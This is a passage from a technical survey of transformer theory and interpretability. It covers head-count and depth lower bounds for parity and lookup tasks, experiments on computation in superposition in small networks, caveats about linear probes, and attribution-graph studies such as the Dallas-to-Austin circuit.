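which is a constant plus a multiple of $x$. The same holds for the weight times the copied value. A head's contribution to a linear readout is therefore a ratio $N_h/D_h$ of two such expressions, added up over the tokens. The classifier checks whether

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{N_h}{D_h}-\tau$$

is positive. All the $D_h$ are positive, so multiplying by their product doesn't change the sign, and the result is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most $H$. With a polynomial readout of degree $D$ instead of a linear one, the degree is at most $DH$.

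The threshold degree of a yes/no function is the smallest degree of any polynomial that is positive exactly when the answer is yes. For the parity of $n$ bits, where yes means an odd number of ones, it is $n$. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) gives a short argument for this. In a polynomial of lower degree, every term leaves out at least one bit. Suppose we add up the polynomial's values over all inputs, with a plus sign if the number of ones is odd and a minus sign if it is even. Flipping a bit that a term leaves out reverses the sign but doesn't change the term, so each term's contributions cancel in pairs and the total is 0. But if the polynomial had the right sign on every input, every contribution would be positive, and the total could not be 0.

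Parity therefore requires

$$H\times D\ge n.$$

For 12 bits, that means 12 heads with a linear readout, four heads with a cubic readout, or one head with a readout of degree 12. Hsu and Xu construct attention layers that achieve every such combination.

The number of heads needed is also known exactly for other functions that depend only on the number of ones. A linear readout needs one head for each time the function's value changes as the number of ones increases from 0 to $n$. This count of changes is also the function's threshold degree. AND, OR and majority change once, so they need one head. "Exactly one token is a 1" changes twice, so it needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs $n$ heads. But if at most five tokens can be ones, parity changes at most five times, and five heads are enough for any number of tokens.

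Two other results relax the assumptions. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, lets the query depend on the last bit and the readout be a ratio of polynomials. The number of heads times the readout's degree must still be at least $n/4$. Hsu also derives a weaker bound for ReLU readouts that depends on their width, their depth and the margin by which they separate the answers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can't compute parity on long enough inputs, even with its feed-forward part, though four layers are enough. The proof counts how many single-bit flips change the answer on an average input. For parity, all $n$ flips do, but for a one-layer transformer of fixed size the number can't grow much faster than $\sqrt n$.

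### What the head count leaves out

A classifier can have the right sign everywhere and still be a poor probe. For three-bit parity, three heads can produce the score

$$\frac{(0.5-c)(1.5-c)(2.5-c)}{(c+1)(c+2)(c+3)},$$

where $c$ is the number of ones. For $c=0,1,2,3$ the score is 0.313, −0.016, 0.006 and −0.016. The signs alternate correctly, but interference of 0.02 would reverse three of them.

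Three heads can also produce exactly 0, 1, 0 and 1, since the cutoff and the three heads give four numbers to adjust. The heads then have to write larger values that mostly cancel, and one can calculate how large. Consider heads that don't use positional information. Each one's contribution to the readout has the form $a+b/(1+\lambda c)$, apart from a special case in which it is a straight line in $c$. Call the difference between its contributions for all zeros and for all ones its swing. If the readout gives parity to within $\varepsilon$, then

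$$\text{sum of all swings}\ \ge\ 2^{n-1}(1-2\varepsilon).$$

This follows from the same sum with alternating signs as before. Parity itself gives a total of $2^{n-1}$ in size, and errors change this by at most $2^n\varepsilon$. Constants and straight lines contribute nothing when $n\ge2$. For $\lambda>0$, the remaining contributions follow from the identity

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n}(-1)^c\binom nc\frac1{1+\lambda c}=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{j\lambda}{1+j\lambda}.$$

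The swing is $b$ times the last factor of this product, in absolute value, and the other factors are below 1, so no head contributes more than its swing. (For negative $\lambda$ we count zeros instead of ones.)

For two bits and no error, the swings must add up to at least 2, and those in the XOR example add up to 2.5. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the minimum total is about 410 for 10 bits and 420,000 for 20 bits, however many heads the layer has. With 20 bits, errors of a millionth of each head's swing could shift the reading by 0.42. So the 20 heads that parity requires in exact arithmetic would be of little use in a stream with ordinary interference.

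### Functions that need many heads

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, ask how many heads an arbitrary yes/no function of $n$ bits needs, again with a fixed query and a linear readout. (An AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.)

One head can separate exactly the functions that a linear classifier could separate if it read all the tokens directly. By this standard, a head with a fixed query moves information without computing anything new. Under the stricter standard of a small $\varepsilon$, however, a head can do better than a linear readout. If "0" tokens get 999 times the weight of "1" tokens, a single head outputs 0, 0.001 and 1 for two-token inputs with zero, one and two "1" tokens. This is AND with an error of 0.001, compared with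 ¼ for the best linear readout.

The threshold degree is always a lower bound on the number of heads, but not always the exact number. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits, written as signs $s_1,\dots,s_5$ and $t_1,\dots,t_5$ that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The answer is yes when

$$\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j t_j\Big)-3\sum_i s_it_i>0.$$

The function has threshold degree 2 but needs at least three heads. Two heads can produce only quadratic polynomials that are sums of two products of linear functions, and no such polynomial has the right signs for this function.

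Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all functions of $n$ bits need many more heads, on the order of $2^n/n^2$, and that $2^n$ heads are enough for every function. The proof of the lower bound counts functions, as the parameter bounds for feed-forward layers do, but it also covers weights of unlimited precision. A layer with $H$ heads depends on about $Hn$ numbers, and varying them can produce at most $2^{O(Hn^2)}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. Extra width can't make up for missing heads, because an embedding dimension of $2H+1$ is enough for any function that $H$ heads can compute.

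Nobody has found a specific function that needs exponentially many heads. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether some specific function is easy for a few layers with a moderate number of heads but needs exponentially many heads in a single layer.

### Looking something up in two steps

Depth matters when what a model must look up depends on something it has to find first. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) studies perhaps the simplest case. The input is a row of $n$ bits and an index $i$, and the answer is the $i$th bit. If the index comes last and the model answers there, one small attention layer is enough, since the query can contain $i$. If the index comes first and the model answers at a fixed end token, one small layer isn't enough, even with unlimited precision. Two layers are enough, because the end token can fetch the index in the first and use it to look up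 the bit in the second.

Looking up a fact about a fact is harder. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt with $n$ sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", $n$ sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and the question of what John's mother does. Mathematically, the model has to compute $f(g(x))$, where $g$ gives the mother and $f$ the profession. They prove that one layer with $H$ heads of dimension $d_h$ and $p$ bits of precision can't always answer correctly if

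$$H(d_h+1)p<n\log_2 n.$$

The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows the question. Each head's output at the question is a fraction, and each person can compute their own share of its numerator and denominator. For each head, Faye only needs to send Xavier $d_h$ numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. At $p$ bits per number, this comes to $H(d_h+1)p$ bits for the whole layer. But Faye doesn't know that the question leads to Helen, so Faye has to describe the entire function $f$, which takes $n\log_2n$ bits.

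A layer with 96 heads of 128 dimensions at 16-bit precision can pass on about 198,000 bits, so it must fail on some prompts with more than about 14,400 people. If the functions are random and there are twice as many people, it answers incorrectly at least 18% of the time. The bound holds whatever feed-forward processing follows the attention.

The induction task is also a two-step lookup. As Rajaraman and colleagues recount, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in 2024 that a single layer can do it only if the product $Hd_hp$ grows in proportion to the length of the text. Two small layers are enough, so the second layer in the induction circuit greatly reduces the size needed. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a single layer with $H$ heads can't follow a chain of $H+1$ such lookups, whatever its dimension or precision.

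### Longer chains

For models with several layers, earlier limits relied on unproven conjectures about computation. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit without one. Their task is a chain of $L$ functions, where each function takes the previous result and one more number from the question:

$$i_1=f_1(w_1),\quad i_2=f_2(w_2,i_1),\quad\dots,\quad i_L=f_L(w_L,i_{L-1}).$$

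A model with $L+1$ layers needs only a few heads, with dimensions that grow as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. A model with $L$ layers fails whenever

$$Hd_hp\le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The proof depends on causal masking, which prevents a position from attending to later ones. The prompt lists the functions in reverse, so the one needed last comes first. The positions that describe $f_L$ can't attend to the rest of the chain, so nothing computed there can depend on which values of $f_L$ will matter. Chen and colleagues assign each function to a different player and treat each layer as one round of messages. After each round, they identify a large set of possible functions that would have led to the same messages. If such a set remains after $L$ rounds, some of its functions require different answers, but the model gives the same answer for all of them.

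Without masking, about $\log L$ layers are enough. A one-layer model can also solve the task if it writes out its intermediate results, one step per function.

The numbers in this theorem are far from practical ones. For a prompt of a million tokens and $L=2$, the right side is $10^{6/256}\approx1.06$, so the theorem excludes only a model with one head, one dimension and one bit. Excluding even $Hd_hp=2$ would require a prompt of $2^{256}$ tokens. The theorem shows that depth and width aren't interchangeable as prompts grow without limit, but it gives no estimate of how many layers a particular chain requires.

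This still seems to be the strongest bound of its kind. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same model of communication for its own limits on width. In July 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues described limits for several layers at unlimited precision as an open problem, even with masking. At fixed precision, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that deeper transformers can solve more problems. It translates between transformers and programs in a small language called C-RASP while preserving depth, and shows that for every depth there is a problem that no shallower program of any length solves. In experiments, these depths closely matched the depths that trained transformers needed for such problems.

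### Building up a sentence layer by layer

Depth seems useful for grammars as well as for chains. In a grammar, words form phrases, phrases form larger phrases, and the largest form a sentence. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers that follow this structure. It assumes that every sentence's tree has the same fixed depth, so phrases of the same kind can't nest without limit. The model must give almost all of its probability to words that the grammar allows next.

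The construction builds phrases from the bottom up. Attention heads bring neighboring parts together, and feed-forward layers combine them into the next level's phrases. The attention weights depend only on position, so attention is linear and all the nonlinear steps happen in the feed-forward layers. Each type of phrase has its own vector in the residual stream, which the next level reads. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar.

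The number of neurons grows with the square of the number of grammar rules and in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes. If the start symbol has three children and every other phrase has two or three, there are up to 1,728 shapes for trees of depth 3 and up to 6.6 billion for trees of depth 4, even though a sentence at depth 4 has at most 81 words. So the construction keeps the network small only for grammars with few tree shapes. It also comes without a lower bound on the number of layers, so fewer might be enough.

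### Separate tokens and overlapping features

All these results take their inputs as separate tokens, whereas a later layer of a language model receives several overlapping features at each position.

| Result | Each position holds | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, parity and other head counts | one bit | arbitrary, in any dimension |
| Minimum and maximum | one number | copied vectors may overlap |
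| Composition and chains | tokens that describe functions | arbitrary, counted in bits |
| Grammars | one word at the start | perpendicular |

The limits on composition and chains come from counting how many bits can pass between positions, so they apply to any way of storing features. The limits on the number of heads hold whatever vector represents each token, even a sum of many feature vectors, so they also apply to the first attention layer of a model that uses superposition. They no longer hold once a position contains information about other tokens, because an earlier layer may already have done the computation.

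They also fail when two features share a position. Suppose one position stores two yes/no features $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a constant. A head at a fixed token gives this position the score $-10+20(z_1+z_2)$ and copies the number $2-z_1-z_2$ from it. A default position has a score of 0 and contributes nothing. If neither feature is active, the head attends to the default position and outputs almost 0. If one is active, it outputs almost 1, and if both are, it copies exactly 0, so a single head computes the XOR of the two features. The earlier proof fails here because the attention weight is the exponential of a sum, which multiplies the effects of features at the same position instead of adding them.

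If their vectors overlapped, as Nandakumar and colleagues say they do in trained models, both constructions would also need changes to tolerate interference. The parity construction would have to tolerate much more than the grammar construction, because the values it writes are so large.

A theorem joining the two lines of work would assume that the stream at every position has the form $Az+e$, with at most $k$ active features and reading errors below $\varepsilon$. For a list of new features, each combining old ones from several positions, it would give the number and size of the heads that make all of them readable to within some $\varepsilon'$. A lower bound would have to include $\varepsilon'$, since the head count alone doesn't account for the margin. Parts of this theorem exist. Adler's capacity result allows for overlapping items in the attention scores but doesn't cover what the heads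 copy. Hsu and Xu limit the copied vectors but not the scores, and describe the two results as complementary.

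## Whether training finds these constructions in small networks

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, and it may never arrive at anything like the hand-built solutions. Finding the new features by probing a small trained network would not show that training built them, because a probe can also find them in an untrained layer.

### Untrained layers already contain the ANDs

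Hänni and colleagues study a feed-forward layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases. They prove that, for a fixed number of active features, $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons are enough to make every pairwise AND readable to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability.

To read "1 and 2", we sort the neurons into two groups by whether their weights for features 1 and 2 have the same sign or opposite signs. The reading is the difference between the two groups' average outputs, divided by a constant. The table gives the expected values when the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are active.

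| Active features | Same-sign average | Opposite-sign average | Difference divided by 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |

If only one of the two features is active, the sign of the other feature's weight makes no difference. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the two cases give different outputs after the ReLU. With 10,000 neurons, the typical error is about 0.03. Other active features narrow this difference and add noise, so the error grows with the number of active features, $k$.

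A successful probe for an AND therefore doesn't show that training produced the AND, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes have found arbitrary XORs in language models. Better evidence would be a network that computes more than it could without sharing neurons between computations.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes what seemed to be such a network. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $A$ writes them along 100 directions of a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 neurons reads the stream and adds its output back to it, and $A^\top$ then reads out 100 results. Result $i$ should be $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the neurons only have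 to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

If each neuron computes only one function, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and leave out the other 50. An omitted ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline, and each of its neurons contributed to several functions.

Braun and colleagues were cautious about what this meant. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, couldn't settle the matter, and called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead. (They had built the network to test a method for splitting weights into components.)

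Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual stream. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so reading the inputs back with $A^\top$ gives $A^\top Ax$ and not exactly $x$. The neurons have to make up the difference, and their real target is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-A^\top A.$$

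Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and varied $M$. With the original $M$, they reproduced the earlier results. With $M=0$, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without the term. When they filled $M$ with random numbers, the gain over the baseline grew until the numbers reached a size of about 0.03, then shrank.

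A short calculation shows why there was nothing to gain without $M$, at least when one input is active at a time. (Bhagat and colleagues found that this case behaves much like other very sparse inputs.) Suppose only input $j$ is active, with a positive value $v$. The neurons have no biases, so the outputs are $v$ times column $j$ of the matrix

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}).$$

This matrix has rank at most 50, but it should equal the $100\times100$ identity. Any matrix of rank at most 50 differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. The baseline of computing half of the functions and ignoring the rest has an error of exactly 50, so no way of sharing neurons can beat it under squared error here.

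With mixing, the matrix has to approximate $I+M$ instead. The best rank-50 approximation keeps the 50 strongest directions of $I+M$ and loses less than 50 in total. This fits another of the paper's findings, that the trained neurons read and write mostly within the subspace of $M$'s top 50 eigenvectors. The network must also fit $Mx$ when the inputs are negative, so this is only part of the mechanism. Bhagat and colleagues factorized $M$ to derive weights that beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network, and they leave the rest unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

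### Changing the loss

The network may still be able to share neurons if it minimizes a loss other than squared error. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that $M=0$, and trained on the average fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time.

They compared the errors of the 100 features by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This ratio is 0 if all errors are equal, and 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. Training with squared error gave a ratio of 0.999. Replacing the exponent 2 with 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, with almost no variation between random seeds.

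The rank calculation helps explain the change. Suppose each active feature's output reaches only half its correct value, and the network also leaks about 0.05 into each of the other 99 outputs. The squared errors add up to $0.25+0.25=0.5$ per active feature, the same as the baseline's average. But the fourth powers add up to about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. Sharing can at best match the baseline under squared error, but it does much better under the fourth power because many small errors then add up to much less than one large error.

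The trained network's outputs rise to about 0.81 of their correct values. For a matrix of rank 50 with that average on the diagonal, the squared errors add up to at least $81^2/50-62\approx69$, compared with 50 for the baseline, which ignores half the features. Training on squared error therefore does not favor the shared solution.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also determined how the shared solution works. The input weights cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix nearly inverts the input matrix. When they moved the activations one feature had produced onto the neurons of a second feature with a set of the same size, the largest output was always the second feature's.

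Replacing all the input weights with two values and the output matrix with a scaled pseudoinverse gives a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. The baseline's loss is 28 times as high, but because the loss uses fourth powers of the errors, its errors are only about 2.3 times as large. The particular sets of neurons hardly matter. Purely random sets of five give 1.90 times the trained loss, and sets adjusted to reduce their overlaps give 1.12 times.

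This closely resembles the random subsets in the hand-built universal AND. But each function here depends on a single input, so the network never combines two features. The task also has only one layer, so it doesn't test error correction. Larger versions have been studied less closely. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly (a ratio of 0.06), but the paper doesn't report whether the network used the same kind of code.

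Borobia and colleagues found that the loss function had the same effect in 400 small networks of four widths. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum average interference, and they had at least one feature that no linear readout could recover, even with only one feature active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error stayed within 0.02% of the minimum. In the widest of these, all features remained readable in the worst case until about ten were active.

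### Networks trained on pairwise ANDs

The 2025 paper *Compressed Computation* tested the universal AND itself. Its networks had 100 yes/no inputs, usually with three active, and between 20 and 10,000 neurons. A trained linear readout had to return the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Pairs with both inputs active are rare, so the loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two active inputs.

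The networks solved the task using neurons connected to every input, rather than to the sparse subsets that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Each connection had one of two weights, seemingly assigned at random. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, one for each combination of weights. The table shows the output of each class for a bias of 0.05, leaving out all other inputs.

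| Active inputs | Both weights high | First high, second low | First low, second high | Both weights low | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the averages of the two classes with equal weights, subtracts those of the two mixed classes, and multiplies the result by 4. This is nearly the same readout that works for an untrained layer. When the experimenter froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared. The two-valued weights reduced the loss by a constant factor, so most of what the network needed was already there before training.

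Even with 10,000 neurons, enough to give each AND its own, the network spread every AND over all the neurons. By the paper's approximate analysis, the variance of a reading is of order $k^2/d$ for this dense solution and $k/\sqrt d$ for the sparse one, up to logarithms. Individual neurons are noisier in the dense solution, but each reading averages over many more of them. Training also penalized large weights, which favors spreading a computation out. Hänni and colleagues designed the sparse construction to limit the error on every allowed input, not the average error.

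The dense solution requires that few features be active. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks returned roughly $0.4(z_i+z_j)$, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. This function is linear, so it computes nothing new. Other networks left the input weights near their starting values and relied on the readout.

Both experiments gave the network a separate target for every function. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, instead trained networks with a single yes/no output. In one example, 16 inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be "yes" if both inputs in at least one pair are active. The layer has 16 neurons.

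After training, paired inputs have positive weights on the same neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, share six of the neurons that push the output toward "yes". Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and share only two, so activating them together produces a much weaker signal. Other neurons push toward "no" when only one member of a pair is active. If the network has had enough data to learn the formula well, this pattern is so regular that one can usually recover the whole formula from the input weights alone, by matching each input with the one whose weights are most similar in absolute value.

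Gradient descent thus found a version of the output-channel design that Adler and Shavit had earlier built by hand. This isn't yet computation in superposition, because 16 neurons are enough to give each of the eight pairs its own. The network shared neurons between pairs anyway, and Adler and colleagues suspect this is because there are many more solutions with overlapping sets of neurons than without.

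They then tried harder formulas, in which each clause requires four inputs out of 32 to be active. Errors began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons, whether the layer had 16, 32 or 64 of them. A count explains why. About half the neurons push toward "yes", and about half of each neuron's 32 input weights are positive. A clause needs four positive weights on one neuron, so if the sets don't overlap, $d$ neurons have room for about

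$$\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{16}{4}=2d$$

such groups. With as many clauses as neurons, each clause gets two on average, and errors set in just around there. Adler and colleagues remark that the network seems to have no "Plan B", and say plainly that these networks don't really achieve superposition. With a single output, a network also never has to make each AND separately readable, so this limit needn't apply to a layer whose ANDs go to different places.

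### A layer that selects instead of storing

A model could store Michael Jordan's birthplace in its feed-forward weights, with neurons that detect the person and the question together. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines a different arrangement, in which the vector for the person is already a sum of attribute vectors, one for each relation, such as birthplace and occupation. The feed-forward layer then only has to select the one for the relation in the question.

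The selection is a combination of features. If $c$ is one binary digit of a stored attribute and $r$ is 1 when the question concerns that attribute's relation, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(c+r-1)$ returns $c$ if the relation matches and 0 otherwise. The "Michael Jordan" neuron does the same computation, but this one works for every person in the data. For $N$ people and $R$ relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding dimension and a layer width of order $R\log N$ are enough, although there are $NR$ facts. The total number of parameters isn't much smaller than in other designs, because the embedding table must still store the facts.

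One-layer transformers with trainable embeddings perfectly recalled random facts about 4,096 subjects using 128 dimensions, in every case tested from 2 to 16 relations. The 16-relation case had 65,536 facts. With embeddings frozen at random values, 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. For eight relations, the required dimension grew logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were trainable. When they were frozen, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the feed-forward width was fixed, and in proportion to the square root of that number if the width grew along with the embeddings.

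In linear-access terms, each combination of a relation and an attribute is a feature. There are 65,536 features, and 16 are active for each subject. Vompa's formula for random directions would require about 2,100 dimensions at an error of one half, but the task here is easier because the model only has to rank the right attribute above the other 4,095, not recover every value.

Several tests support the proposed mechanism:

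- A separate linear map for each relation recovered the attribute from the subject's embedding almost perfectly, on subjects not used to fit the map. With frozen embeddings it did no better than chance.
- Changing one stored attribute in the activations changed the model's answer for that relation and mostly left its answers for the others alone.
- With too few dimensions, the model mixed up relations. At 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78–84% of its errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, against 0.4% by chance.

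In the most telling experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They used the linear maps to calculate an embedding for each subject that contained its new attributes. The frozen layer answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. It couldn't have memorized those facts, so it must have learned a selection rule that works on whatever the embeddings contain.

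The rule covers only one step. To answer a question such as "who is the mother of the wife of $x$?" in the same way, an embedding would have to hold an answer for every pair of relations, which is 256 answers for 16 relations. Alternatively, a much wider layer could store the facts, or the model could write out the intermediate answer, look up the wife's embedding, and apply the same rule again. Random facts are also the hardest case, since real facts have patterns that a network can exploit.

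### Checking a claimed construction

A network that computes every function roughly can have the same average loss as one that computes half of them perfectly, so each feature's error has to be measured separately. The result depends on which inputs are included. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot each feature's error on inputs where the feature is positive, and by that measure the shared code is far better than the baseline. The plot leaves out the leakage into inactive outputs, which makes the code worse under squared error.

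Similar errors across features aren't enough to show successful sharing either. The network with the mixing term treated all 100 features about equally, with weights that supplied around 70% of the correct response for each. A plot of its errors would have looked like successful sharing, and only the control with $M=0$ showed where the gain came from. For claims about geometry or readability, the appropriate control is a random network of the same shape. Random directions already have nearly the minimum interference, so the codes that Borobia and colleagues trained on the fourth power did no better on that measure. The trained codes could tolerate more active features before a linear readout failed, but their advantage over untrained codes fell from 42% in the narrowest networks to 18% in the widest.

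An intervention can test whether the network uses the code the researcher describes, but it may cover only part of the computation. Moving activations from one feature's neurons to another's bypasses the input weights and the ReLU, so it confirms how the network reads the code but doesn't test how the network produces it. Replacing the facts in the embeddings sends new inputs through the whole frozen layer, so a layer that had only memorized the old answers would answer incorrectly.

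## Testing for composed features in language models

The researchers who trained these small networks chose the features themselves, so they knew what to look for and what to disturb. In a language model, researchers must first find the features. They then need evidence that the model computes a new feature from earlier ones and that later layers use it.

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the input features are "the previous word is Michael" and "this word is Jordan". The computed feature is "Michael Jordan", and its later use is to make "basketball" more likely after the final "of". A test could have four steps:

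1. Read the computed feature in texts with both words, with only one of them, and with neither. If $g$ is the average reading, calculate
$$I=g(\text{both})+g(\text{neither})-g(\text{Michael only})-g(\text{Jordan only}).$$
This is 0 for any linear readout of the two stored words and 1 for an exact AND.
2. Remove one input feature from the activations and leave the other. The computed feature should disappear, and unrelated features should stay the same.
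3. Replace the computed feature with the one for "Michael Phelps". The prediction should change to "swimming".
4. Repeat these interventions at other positions and along unrelated directions. They should have little effect.

Random neurons already make ANDs readable, so an untrained layer can pass step 1. Only the interventions can show that the model uses the feature.

### What a successful probe establishes

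Step 1 relies on a linear probe. An accurate probe may have found a direction dedicated to the feature, or only a useful combination of many numbers that mostly track other things. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements to distinguish these cases. One reverses the probe to measure how much of the variation in the activations the features explain. Another checks whether the features account for the directions in which the activations vary most. The last tests whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another.

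In their simulation with two hidden variables, a probe couldn't distinguish three networks that the reversed measurement separated clearly:

| Network with 1,024 neurons | Variance of the variables that a probe explains | Variance of the activations that the variables explain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 100% | about 20% |
| Trained | 100% | 78% |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 100% | 99% |

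They also tested the image model DINOv3 on drawings with 12 known position coordinates. A probe explained 88% of the variance in the coordinates, but the coordinates explained only 18% of the variance in the model's activations and 2% in those of an untrained copy. When they applied a probe trained on one drawing style to another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. In the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

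The reversed measurement is a poor test for features in superposition. If a layer stores a million independent features of equal strength, each explains only a millionth of the variance, even when the representation is perfectly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that two of their measurements score such features too low and that transfer tests detect them better. For example, one could train a probe for "Michael Jordan" on sports news and test it on film reviews. If the probe still worked, that would be evidence that the feature has a stable direction, but not that any later layer uses it.

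### Replacing neurons with sparse features

To intervene on a feature, a researcher has to know where the model writes it and what reads it. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the same input, using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit serves as a feature, with a probe vector $b_i$ and a representation vector $a_i$. The feature's value $z_i$ is its reading if that reading exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

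All the nonlinearity of the feed-forward layers is now in these thresholds. If we also hold attention patterns and normalization at their values for one prompt, everything between two features is linear. Setting normalization aside, a feature $s$ then contributes

$$z_s\,(b_t^\top a_s)$$

to the reading of a later feature $t$ at the same position by the direct route through the residual stream. If an attention head with matrix $M$ carries it from another position with weight $P$, the contribution is $z_s\,P\,(b_t^\top Ma_s)$. Adding up the contributions over all paths gives the total direct influence of $s$ on $t$. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

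A researcher can't tell from the arrows alone what function a feature computes. Suppose two inputs each contribute 0.6. If the feature's threshold is 1, it activates only when both inputs are present, so it computes an AND. If the threshold is 0.5, either input is enough, so it computes an OR. On a prompt with both inputs, the arrows are the same for both functions, so the researcher has to remove one input to tell which one the feature computes.

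Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. Their largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the feed-forward layers, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

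To study a single prompt, researchers add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", so the output matches the original model's exactly by construction. Shi and colleagues distinguish replacing activations without changing behavior from explaining the mechanism, because a substitute can produce the same output in a different way.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their attribution graphs with interventions in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When they perturbed both the model and its replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. Attribution graphs are therefore more reliable for single links than for long chains.

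### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known application is to a two-step question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". They also found a shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" step.

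They tested the links by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" led to words that weren't capitals.
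- Replacing "Texas" with the "California" features from a similar question about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Replacing "Texas" with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" feature. It is weaker evidence that the model computes an AND, because addition could produce the same answers. For example, if "Texas" adds 1 to the score of every Texan city and "capital" adds 1 to the score of every state capital, Austin gets the highest score because it receives both.

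| Next word | From "Texas" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Houston | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Austin scores highest, and replacing "Texas" with "California" makes Sacramento score highest instead. Without "capital", Austin ties with Houston, and without "Texas", it ties with the other capitals. The "say Austin" features have thresholds and may well compute a real AND, but confirming this requires measuring their $I$.

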